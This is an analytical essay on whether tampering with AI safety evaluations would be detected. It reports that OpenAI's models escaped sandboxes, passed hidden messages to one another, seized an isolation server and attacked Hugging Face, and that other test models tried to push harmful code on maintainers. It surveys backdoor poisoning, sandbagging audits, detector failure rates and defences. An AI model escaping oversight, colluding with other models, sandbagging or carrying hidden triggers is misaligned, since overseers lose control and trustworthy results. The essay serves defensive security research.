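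The American government's computers may be no safer. In June an official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours during an authorised test. The official added that this didn't mean the model could have exploited the flaws in that time, as The Siasat Daily's *Anthropic AI found vulnerabilities in US govt systems* reports. Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a Senate hearing that the model broke into almost all of the classified systems. If weaknesses are this common, an intruder looking for weak targets has no particular reason to pick an AI developer.

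Cathedral's intrusion is mostly relevant to the risk of outsiders spying on safety tests or leaking their results. Employees may discuss draft results in the same chat service and meetings, though nobody has reported that Cathedral read any. Personnel records could also help a foreign intelligence service work out who runs evaluations and who might accept an offer. But sales and payroll systems don't run graders, so the intrusion is little evidence of whether an outsider could falsify a score.

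### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale. It called the companies' systems highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones, and said their misuse could be catastrophic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

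Level three protects against criminal syndicates and insiders but not state hackers, so a developer just short of it might fail to stop an intruder who had taken over an embedded evaluator's account.

EconoTimes doesn't name the reviewers, describe their access or include a response from either company, so it's hard to tell how much the rating is worth. Reviewers who spent weeks trying to break in, with help from the company's engineers, could have found weaknesses the company didn't know about, whereas interviews and documents would mostly have shown them what the company already believed about its security. The companies might also have fixed some of the problems before the article appeared. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already estimated that leading developers were at roughly SL3, but the agreement adds confidence only if the reviewers reached their view independently.

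Other articles, including *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Hindustan Times, 2026) and *Anthropic und OpenAI* (Dobler, 2026), repeated the finding within a day. They were passing on one newspaper's report, so they don't make the finding more reliable.

The companies' own behaviour is consistent with a rating of about level three. Anthropic had announced four days earlier that it was delaying its next model, partly to secure the weights. Its internal checks had found more than 18,000 security issues, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, which cites Reuters. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious, and a company that searches harder will find more. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that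 both companies have also been hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. This hiring shows what the companies are worried about, but not how well they could resist an attack.

RAND's levels are about the security of model weights, which neither Hacktron nor Cathedral reached, so three researchers with a budget of a few thousand dollars could still get into a company near level three. This also means the December rating is probably too optimistic as a guide to the safety of test records.

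### One contractor behind several accidents

In the summer's accidents, the attackers were the models under test. These accidents are relevant here because they revealed information about developers' testing systems, particularly how many developers depend on the same supplier.

That supplier is Irregular, which describes the cause of one group of accidents in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Irregular wrote a scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get access to a database. Its engineers made up a name for the company and checked whether anyone was using it, but they missed a little-known website with that name. They also accidentally left internet access on. The models attacked the simulated company in nearly all runs, but attacked the real one in a handful.

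According to Irregular, its customers' later disclosures all stem from this one scenario. Anthropic disclosed first, on 30 July. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, OpenAI reported that its models had attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests and that Irregular had told it of related incidents at other developers. Google disclosed a similar accident in September, but Irregular doesn't name its customers, so it's unclear from its account alone whether Google used the same scenario.

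Irregular's mistakes in one scenario therefore affected tests at three or more competing companies. A saboteur inside Irregular's systems could presumably have affected as many. If the saboteur made a scenario slightly too easy or too hard, every customer's scores would be wrong in the same direction, so no developer's results would stand out as a warning. The scenario's flaw was an accident, and Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. The flaw still shows that a mistake in a shared test can pass through several companies' safety reviews before any of them catches it.

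Irregular also has little time to investigate an odd result, because it runs thousands of simulations before a model's release and usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver its findings.

Sharing a contractor also has a benefit, because one customer's discovery can protect the others. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular says it fixed the scenario before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. CyberScoop dates OpenAI's accident to 29 July. If the test ran that day, the faulty scenario was still in use two days after Anthropic's warning, but 29 July could instead be when OpenAI learned of an older run.

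### Mistaken beliefs about isolation

Anthropic thought its models had no internet access during Irregular's tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the contractor. Irregular says realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, so an open connection wasn't unusual enough to alarm its staff. It now plans to agree each test's setup with its customers in writing.

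OpenAI's staff wrongly believed that each model's sandbox was cut off from the internet and from the other sandboxes. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* relays a timeline that two OpenAI researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in August. During training on 8 May, a model began probing the limits of its sandbox, and models were soon leaving one another messages. By 26 May one of them had reached the internet. On 26 June an agent took full control of the server meant to keep the models isolated.

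About a week later the agents overloaded that server and it crashed, which finally alerted OpenAI's staff. They wiped the server, fixed the flaws that the agents had used and resumed training, assuming that the sandboxes were isolated again. But they hadn't noticed the messages, so they did nothing to stop the models from communicating again, and within days the agents had retaken the server. This time the agents spread through OpenAI's network and attacked Hugging Face.

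The British government's AI Security Institute made a different kind of mistake by misjudging what the models would do. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking, so no model escaped. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took 19 malicious actions in all, which included trying to slip harmful code into a public software project and inventing people to press its maintainers to accept it. The institute said it had not expected behaviour of this extent and severity.

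A saboteur could exploit errors like those at Anthropic and OpenAI. If a developer is sure that a test cluster has no outside connection, its staff have little reason to watch for outside traffic, and an intruder who opened a connection might go unnoticed for the same reason the models did. One lesson OpenAI listed from the Hugging Face attack was that its controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

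One barrier at Anthropic seems to have held. By the company's own account, the machines it used for these tests were separate from its sensitive internal systems and could not access them. An intruder who entered through the test environment would therefore have needed another way to reach customer data, and probably the weights too.

### How long it took to notice

| Event | When it began | How it came to light | Time unnoticed |
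|---|---|---|---|
| Models misbehaving in OpenAI's sandboxes | 8 May | A server crashed in early July | About eight weeks |
| Claude's attacks during Irregular's tests | April, for the earliest | Anthropic searched its records on 23 and 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks, for the earliest |
| Attacks during the AI Security Institute's tests | Unclear | Staff saw unusual data transfers on 28 July | Unknown |
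| Hacktron's access to OpenAI | 23 to 25 July | Hacktron reported it | No earlier alarm known |
| Cathedral's access to Anthropic | By early October | Monitoring flagged part of it before Cathedral's report | Probably short |

CafeF's *Hãng AI phải hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* (2026) reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the network without permission, but the people in charge of incidents didn't grasp what this meant. Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own AI models and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, almost two months after its staff had seen evidence of a problem and failed to act on it.

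The records of the April attack existed all along, but nobody at Anthropic had looked. Once staff started searching, they found all three incidents within about a day. Gregory Allen, a former AI official at the US Defense Department, told Bloomberg's Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that Anthropic found the attacks only because it had started looking. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, called it negligence that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had caught its own models' break-ins at first.

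Spot checks would probably not have helped. Suppose that each of Anthropic's three incidents took up one of the 141,006 runs in its records. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only about a 2% chance of opening at least one of them:

1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)³ ≈ 2.1%

She would have had to read about 29,000 to have an even chance. Irregular reports similarly rare accidents, in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Automated monitors have trouble too. A model taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so the monitors flag its legitimate attacks along with the real ones.

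Staff who know what to look for can search for it, as Anthropic did when it looked for signs of internet access. That search would have missed a saboteur who changed one score without making an outside connection.

### Would a human intruder have gone unnoticed for as long?

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, OpenAI's agents ran thousands of commands during the attack on Hugging Face, some of them malformed or pointless, and showed "clumsy behaviors that no human would choose". METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents. If OpenAI's staff could overlook that much activity, they might well have taken longer to notice one careful person.

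But the models started inside, with machines and tasks that OpenAI and Irregular had given them. An outsider first has to get in, usually past systems meant to detect intruders. Cathedral's agents came from outside, and Anthropic's monitoring detected some of their activity. The models were also harder to spot because they were taking a hacking test, in which strange commands are normal. An intruder hiding among the test runs would have had the same advantage, but one reading draft risk reports on a file server would not.

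Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the attacks, but this is weak evidence of how soon a developer or a well-run evaluator would notice an intruder. Irregular says that the website in its scenario lacked several common security measures, so its owner would probably have missed a human intruder as well. Hugging Face, which was better prepared, caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

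People may also be more alert now. The AI Security Institute spotted the unusual transfers a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when every organisation that tests models had a reason to check its own traffic. Estimates from the spring could therefore overstate how long an intruder would go unnoticed today, although an intruder who had studied the summer's reports would also know better what to avoid.

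The human cases suggest shorter detection times. Outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview through an evaluation contractor's login for two weeks in April before Bloomberg reported it, and Anthropic then said it was investigating, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Prosecutors say the recordings at OpenAI ran throughout September, and the company found the device on the last day of the month. Both comparisons are imperfect because the Mythos users had a valid login and OpenAI found a physical object. More importantly, an intrusion enters the public record only after somebody discovers it. The longest ones may still be going on, so averaging the known cases would make human intruders look easier to catch than they are.

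## Experiments on whether tampering would be noticed

The accidents of 2026 showed that developers can overlook noisy intruders for weeks. An intruder who changes something and leaves may be even harder to detect, because staff have to notice that a model, test or score isn't what it should be. The more likely they are to notice, the stronger the evidence that a lack of reported tampering means little has occurred.

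If victims notice half of all operations, as assumed in the earlier calculation, fifty operations have only about a 4% chance of producing no clear public case. If victims noticed one in ten instead, and the other two fractions stayed the same, one operation in 80 would become public as a clear case, and the chance of seeing none would be (79/80)⁵⁰, or about 53%. Having no clear public cases would then be only about twice as likely in a world without attacks as in a world with fifty.

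A developer can notice tampering by detecting the intruder or the alteration. Most experiments concern alterations to the model under test, and there is much less evidence about altered tests and scores.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker may be able to alter a model without touching the developer's computers, by planting text where the developer gathers training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, measured how much text this takes. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears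 only when the model meets a particular trigger. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a certain string of text.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but didn't need more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text in the largest models' training data. Someone who read a million tokens (word fragments) of randomly chosen documents from that data, more than the length of *War and Peace*, would have had about a one in a thousand chance of finding a poisoned one.

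Ordinary testing would probably have missed a backdoor like this too. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues further trained an existing Meta model to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally, and it scored similarly on standard benchmarks to a model trained without poisoned data.

The study doesn't show that anyone could do this to a finished commercial model, because it did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into a product. Earlier research on this is inconclusive. In one experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so Banerjee and Aarne went well beyond the evidence when they took the study to suggest that a small number of documents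 could poison a model of any size. Souly and colleagues point out that the developer also has an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can inspect both the data and the model afterwards.

Checking training data can reveal poisoning when enough of the data is poisoned. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 to encourage users towards violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only if the user already held suitable extreme views. They had a Claude model rate how worrying 100 randomly chosen training conversations were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three.

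Each check therefore produced two false alarms per 100 conversations. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Even the weakest poison in this experiment was also thousands of times more concentrated than the poison in the training data of the 2025 study's largest model. Better-disguised data might not raise an alarm at all. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even though researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

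### Searching a finished model

If the data check fails, the developer has to find the flaw in the model itself. Experiments on this differ mainly in what the searchers could do and what they already knew.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide an ability during tests, as somebody seeking a false pass on a dangerous-capability test would want. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a hidden password. A second team of three or four people tried to identify those two. This team had the weights from the start but could train the models only in a second phase.

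In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Lamerton and Roger questioned their disloyal models in several ways, first without the politician's name and then with it.

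Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes an automatic scanner that looks for traces of a backdoor. It prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training text, then checks whether any fragment acts like a trigger. The detection figures come from a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Search | Access or knowledge | Flaws found | False alarms on clean models |
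|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Weights, 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Weights and training, 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | Conversation | 35.5% of runs | No clean models included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Conversation, plus a second model that wrote varied prompts | 58.0% of runs | No clean models included |
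| Lamerton and Roger, politician unknown | Conversation | 0% of attempts | None |
| Lamerton and Roger, politician known | Conversation and the name | 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on model and method | None |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed-response backdoors | Model files | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 |

Access to the weights was not enough in the sandbagging game. After 160 hours the auditors declared only one model fit for use, and it was one of the two that were hiding their abilities. Training access helped them catch it, because its hidden ability came back when they trained it on a single correct answer to a test question. But they dropped their earlier, correct suspicion of the other sandbagger, and ran out of time to try the same training on the test where it underperformed. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed it. The auditors still had far more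 time than Irregular usually gets before a release.

The same training sometimes also improved the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect, and recommended that developers use the training for that purpose. A developer who followed this advice could get a more accurate score without ever learning that somebody had tampered with the model.

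Human auditors have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game, from March 2025, in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods that examine a model's internal workings could recover such objectives, while direct questioning failed under realistic conditions. Those methods require access to the model's weights. In *AuditBench*, though, tools for reading the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools, partly because the AI investigator had trouble guessing correctly from what they revealed. On the hardest models to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

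The scanner's result is impressive but covers an easy kind of backdoor. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft tested it only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The test also included too few clean models to rule out frequent false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

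Two later papers point to further limits. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 random outputs from a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the backdoor, so a scanner that relies on leaked text would have had little relevant text to analyze. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a detector that examines how extra training has changed a model's weights. The detector flagged every backdoor in the experiments, but it also flagged two of six clean models because their developers had used a lower learning rate. A correction removed these false alarms, but the tests used small models, and the threshold for one model family was based on a single clean model.

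Subtle tampering is harder for the attacker. Lamerton and Roger could plant a simple trigger and response with fewer than 900 training samples, but planting a political loyalty took about 60,000, and the loyalty still appeared in only about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it.

### Altered tests

Researchers appear to have done much less work on whether anyone would notice an altered test. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments had an intruder change the questions, the answer key or the sandbox.

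The sandbagging game suggests that a trivial change to a test can greatly affect the results if someone has also tampered with the model. One of the two sandbaggers did badly on a hacking test when the descriptions of its tools had their usual spacing, but did well when the spacing was different. A reviewer comparing two versions of the test would have had no reason to think the spacing mattered.

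Contamination, in which a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers, is a more familiar problem. In the sandbagging game, training on a single worked example raised some honest models' scores, so a small leak might distort a result. However, deliberately training a model on one example is different from mixing a stolen answer key into billions of words of training data. Developers could look for contamination by checking whether a model reproduces test questions from memory. Microsoft found that prompting backdoored models draws out the text used to plant the backdoor more readily than clean training text, but it did not test whether the same prompting would reveal stolen test questions.

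The best evidence about faulty tests is still the accident with Irregular's scenario, which was discovered through outside traffic rather than a review of the scenario. A deliberate flaw that produced no such traffic could have lasted longer.

An odd score may not arouse much suspicion either, because honest tests also produce odd scores. In the sandbagging game, a small model from Meta scored 97% at noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, better than some much larger models. Staff who have seen a few such results may explain away a falsified one.

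### Altered scores

None of these experiments measured how long staff take to notice when a hostile outsider edits a score, a grader or a log. OpenAI did not plan its agents' attempt to attack their grader, so that incident didn't measure this either. Researchers' routine checks on their own graders give some idea of what a developer might catch.

Lamerton and Roger compared their AI grader's verdicts with human ones on 50 conversations. The grader agreed on 45, and all five mistakes were false accusations. Suppose that an attacker had altered the grader so that it wrongly cleared the model in 2% of all conversations. A check of 50 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of these:

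1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The reviewer might then dismiss it as another ordinary mistake, although a careful one would notice that the others ran in the opposite direction.

In the audits, the researchers reviewed every conversation that the grader flagged and threw out the false alarms. This was sensible, but checking only flagged conversations can't reveal those the grader should have flagged and didn't. If a developer also checked only flagged conversations, that would be another reason a false pass could last longer than a false fail.

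Repeating the test is a stronger check, but it is imprecise. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each of 100 tasks, the scores from two untampered runs will differ by about 14 percentage points or more in roughly one comparison in 20. Repetition would expose a large falsification but could easily miss a five-point change, which might be enough to move a result across a threshold. Taylor and colleagues also found that some models' results changed significantly with the computing power of the machine running the test, because slow runs timed out.

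Regrading the stored transcripts avoids most of this noise and costs much less. It works only if the transcripts are genuine, so an attacker who could alter them as well as the score might go undetected. Write-once storage would make the transcripts harder to alter.

### A patient state attacker

A state would have advantages that the people who planted flaws in these experiments did not. The rules of the sandbagging game prohibited training a model to defeat tools that read its internals, although earlier research had shown that this is possible. A state could also test its tampered models against published detection methods and keep only those that passed. Finally, a developer's staff are usually trying to finish a release, whereas auditors in experiments know that there may be something to find. In *AuditBench*, the investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour.

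Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow extra training they used tends to leave a small, readable mark on a model, and that behaviour that develops more gradually might leave less of a mark.

But the experiments also leave out the part of an operation in which a state is most likely to be caught. The researchers had full control of the training, while an intruder would have to reach the training systems unnoticed. An attacker who scattered text on the public internet would avoid that risk but, as Banerjee and Aarne note, couldn't control whether the text got through the developer's filters or had the intended effect. Waiting is also risky, because developers replace their models every few months and may retire a backdoored one before anyone uses the backdoor.

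Developers also have resources the auditors lacked, such as the original data and earlier saved copies of the model. In the sandbagging game, the auditors weren't even allowed to identify the public model from which each suspect model was made. A developer that made full use of these resources would probably do better than the auditors, but it would have to suspect something before it spent hundreds of hours looking.

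The detection rates therefore don't measure the chance of catching a state. They do suggest that the lack of public cases is stronger evidence against some kinds of tampering than others. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to reveal crude sabotage that makes a model less capable, so a long period without reports of it is some evidence that it is rare. A backdoor with a well-chosen trigger could pass the same tests, so the absence of reports is little evidence that such backdoors are rare. A more realistic experiment would hide a tampered model among real release candidates without warning the staff who test them. Banerjee and Aarne have proposed a similar government-led exercise, in which private security companies would try to poison frontier models.

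## Threat models and defences

Staff may not notice careful tampering, so it matters how hard the tampering is to carry out. That depends on the threat model the developer has prepared for, meaning who might attack, what they would want and how they might get it.

### What the developers say they protect

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its competitors do, but it does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The recommendations include most of the demanding security measures.

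Anthropic's main security promise is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025. It described the security half of these protections as guarding model weights against non-state attackers. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that it narrowed the scope further that same month, excluding sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. An engineer who knew the graders well enough to falsify a test could easily count as a sophisticated insider.

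Anthropic recommends much stronger security for more dangerous models. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate AI research, its developer should have security roughly at RAND's SL4 and be able to stop attackers from stealing or modifying the weights. If the model could automate AI research, the developer should also guard against employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

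thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what a good argument is. Anthropic would like outside bodies to judge such arguments eventually. Until they do, a developer can largely decide for itself whether its security is good enough.

| Measure | Attacker in mind | What it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
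| ASL-3 protections | Individuals, small teams and other non-state attackers | Weights, and the filters that block dangerous requests | Promise |
| Security near SL4 | The strongest plausible attackers, including states | Weights, against theft and modification | Recommendation |
| Limits on staff up to the chief executive | Malicious insiders | Internal models and tools | Recommendation |
| Central records of all critical AI development, searched by AI | Insiders, outside attackers and AI models | Models and their training | Goal for 1 January 2027 |
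| Blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default | Thieves and escaping models | Anything on the clusters | Anthropic reported it as done in August 2026 |
| Signatures on the text its models produce internally | Attackers who alter or replace a model | Model outputs | Anthropic reported it as done in October 2026 |

The policy treats test results mainly as something an AI might corrupt. Anthropic warns that models used inside AI companies could manipulate evidence about their own safety. It recommends that, once models do much of the risk analysis, developers consider whether much of that evidence is suspect. A person who edited the same evidence would do the same damage, but the recommendations about human attackers focus on stolen or modified weights and misuse of the models. In a June proposal for regulation, Anthropic (2026) similarly counted the theft and malicious modification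 of weights as critical safety incidents.

Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a common safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights, but this advice would suit test records badly. A competitor would still be interested in those records, especially if the regime made results binding. The advice may be reasonable for weights, since companies under the same rules would have less to fear from each other's models.

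OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning cover testing systems, with write-once transcripts and live monitors, but mainly to protect them from the model being trained. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for stronger security as models become more capable. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework matches its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels, which concern protecting model weights from theft.

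Anthropic also acknowledged a gap in its practice in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had begun a large security drive in April because it thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. After the summer's accidents, it concluded that "what this work missed was evaluations", above all those run by third parties. It had relied on a single layer of defence for many of its tests, the configuration of the test environment.

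### Twelve threats to a remote evaluation

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) set out a threat model for external evaluations in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, listing twelve ways in which an evaluation could go wrong when the evaluator works over a network. They scored each threat from 1 to 5 on the capacity of the organisation behind it, using classes close to RAND's, and from 1 to 5 on intent, meaning how far the threat depends on somebody wanting to cause harm.

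The paper groups its proposed controls by purpose, such as keeping inputs private or verifying outputs. The last column of the table below matches each threat with the control that seems to fit it best.

| Threat | Capacity, intent | Closest control |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accidentally publishes an access key | 1, 1 | Permissions that limit what each key opens |
| A shared test environment exposes data to another team | 2, 2 | Separate networks |
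| An evaluator stores login details carelessly | 3, 2 | Training in handling secrets |
| An outsider sends many queries to work out how the model behaves | 1, 3 | Limits on the permitted queries |
| An attacker talks users or evaluators into giving access | 2, 3 | Training, including simulated breaches |
| An unskilled intruder tries ready-made tools | 1, 4 | Separate networks |
| A phishing campaign collects evaluators' passwords | 2, 4 | Training and limited permissions |
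| Skilled attackers use a known flaw that nobody has fixed | 4, 4 | Separate networks with slow outgoing connections |
| A contractor sabotages the test or leaks from it | 1, 5 | Limited permissions, permanent logs and confidentiality contracts |
| Skilled attackers reconstruct the model's design | 4, 5 | Encryption, protected hardware and limits on queries |
| Elite attackers infer secrets from power use or timing | 5, 5 | Protected hardware, in part |
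| A state steals the weights or manipulates the evaluation | 5, 5 | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the model's identity |

The scores are rough. Publishing a key by accident and storing a password carelessly are almost the same mistake, but their capacity scores differ by two points. The contractor scores 1 for capacity, although the scale puts insiders at 3. The ranking still shows that several of the threats require almost nothing of an attacker. Irregular's accidental internet connection would rank near the top, and ordinary good practice deals with mistakes like that with little effort.

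Most of the twelve threat models end with someone learning a secret. Manipulated results come up mainly where the attacker is a state and, less directly, where an intruder can tamper with the test service. The controls also focus on secrecy, and several are designed to keep the developer's secrets from the evaluator. They are weakest against phishing, because training sometimes fails and permissions don't help when the intruder has a valid login. Russian officers used stolen passwords to get into the anti-doping database in 2016.

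Some of the more ambitious proposals were not ready for use. Homomorphic encryption would let an evaluator run calculations on data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from practical for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that a model passed a test without revealing the model, but they were untried on models that large.

They preferred evaluators to work on the developer's premises. They thought that, without an international regulator, this was feasible only as a voluntary arrangement, because states would fear espionage by foreign inspectors. METR's team at Anthropic is one such arrangement. It removes some of the network threats in the table, but depends more on the developer's own security and on the conduct of six people.

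### Keeping intruders away from the tests

A separate evaluation network prevents the test machines and the rest of the company's computers from reaching each other. In August Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of rules for such networks. Under these rules, the sandbox should have no internet access by default. Its only outside connection should be to the model, and the access keys should be kept outside the sandbox. The evaluator should check this configuration before every evaluation and, under close supervision, let the model try to escape before the real test begins.

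Anthropic wrote these rules to stop models from escaping, but a sandbox without an internet connection is also harder to break into. The rules apply to tests of hacking ability, so an evaluator that tests for biological risks or dishonesty need not follow them. They also don't cover where an evaluator stores its results or how its staff log in.

Separation is never complete, because software and questions have to enter the network and scores have to leave it. An intruder can wait at those entry and exit points. Once somebody pastes a score into a chat message or a draft report, only the office network protects it, and that is where Cathedral's agents got in. Separation also depends on people checking it. OpenAI's staff believed that its sandboxes were isolated while the models inside them were passing messages to one another.

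The principle of least access limits damage by giving each person or program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. Anthropic says it has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. By contrast, its policy for risk reports is to share the final, unredacted version with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have ordinary clearance.

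Suppose, for illustration, that each of 200 readers had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the report or losing control of their account. The chance that at least one would do so is about 18%:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

But having 200 readers also makes the report harder to falsify, because if someone altered a figure in the published version, any of them might remember the original. A developer that worries more about falsified findings than about leaks may therefore want more readers.

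Both measures rely on the person logging in being who they claim to be. A hardware security key is a small device that completes a login only on the genuine website, so it defeats most fake login pages. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to require such a device, along with a written justification and a colleague's approval, before anyone could access weights. It also planned to let staff computers run only approved software, which would probably have blocked malware like that in the phishing emails of May 2024. The plans were non-binding, but Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place. Neither security keys nor software restrictions help much against an intruder who takes over an employee's open session.

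The same plans included regular sweeps of offices for listening devices. OpenAI found the recorder behind its television only after a month, during which prosecutors say it captured dozens of meetings. More frequent sweeps could have shortened the recording, but they would not stop an employee from repeating what he heard.

Anthropic also intended to plant decoys, including fake model weights that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, and to raise an alarm if anyone opened them. A developer could do the same with fake test reports. This might be one of the few ways to catch a spy who reads files without changing them, but it would miss a spy who opens only the files their job requires.

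### Making a change leave a trace

Two-person approval prevents anyone from making a sensitive change alone. Anthropic uses it to protect weights, and a developer could extend it to graders, answer keys and score corrections. An intruder would then need to control two accounts or deceive a second person.

Requiring a second person's approval works only if that person pays attention. In the spring of 2026, automated monitors at Anthropic flagged flaws in some of the environments used for reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Nobody was trying to deceive those reviewers, so a saboteur who disguised a change to a grader as routine maintenance and submitted it in a busy week would have a better chance of getting it past them. Approval by a colleague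 is also a weak check on an executive who can influence that colleague's career.

Logs can help investigators reconstruct an intrusion if the intruder can't rewrite them. In an append-only log, users can add entries but can't edit or delete old ones. One way to detect changes is to store in each entry a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the previous entry. If somebody changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so somebody outside the system has to keep a recent one for comparison.

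Tlaie and Farrell propose a blockchain for this purpose, with several parties holding copies, but acknowledge practical problems with scale and integration. A developer could get much of the benefit more simply by sending the latest hash to its evaluator and board every day, which would reveal nothing about the contents.

A digital signature adds proof of who wrote an entry. The writer signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who steals the secret key can sign false entries. A signature also doesn't show whether an entry is accurate, so if a corrupted grader marks a deceptive answer as honest, a signed, append-only log will preserve the wrong mark.

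Signatures can also show which model took a test. A company that wanted a false pass could have a better-behaved model answer the questions. Tlaie and Farrell propose checking the hash of the model file before the test begins. Anthropic is working on a check that continues while the model runs, because sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), last updated on 19 October, reports a working prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights.

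As part of that project, Anthropic now signs all text passing between its internal systems and its models. So far the signatures have caught one rare and harmless fault, which is mildly encouraging because a system that can catch a rare accident might also catch a deliberate change. The signatures do not help if the attacker poisoned the model before Anthropic recorded which weights were genuine.

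Repeating a test with a second team can expose a falsified score even if no one has found the intruder. The second team needs its own copy of the questions, its own grader and its own machines. If it borrows any of these from the first team, it may reproduce the falsified result.

The test also has to be long enough for a falsified score to stand out from chance. If a model completes half of its tasks, a five-point difference falls outside the range that covers 95% of honest pairs only when each run has about 770 tasks:

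2 × 0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 770

Even then, noise would hide a real five-point change about half the time. Some dangerous-capability tests have far fewer tasks than this, and an evaluator with two or three days before a release can't easily run many more.

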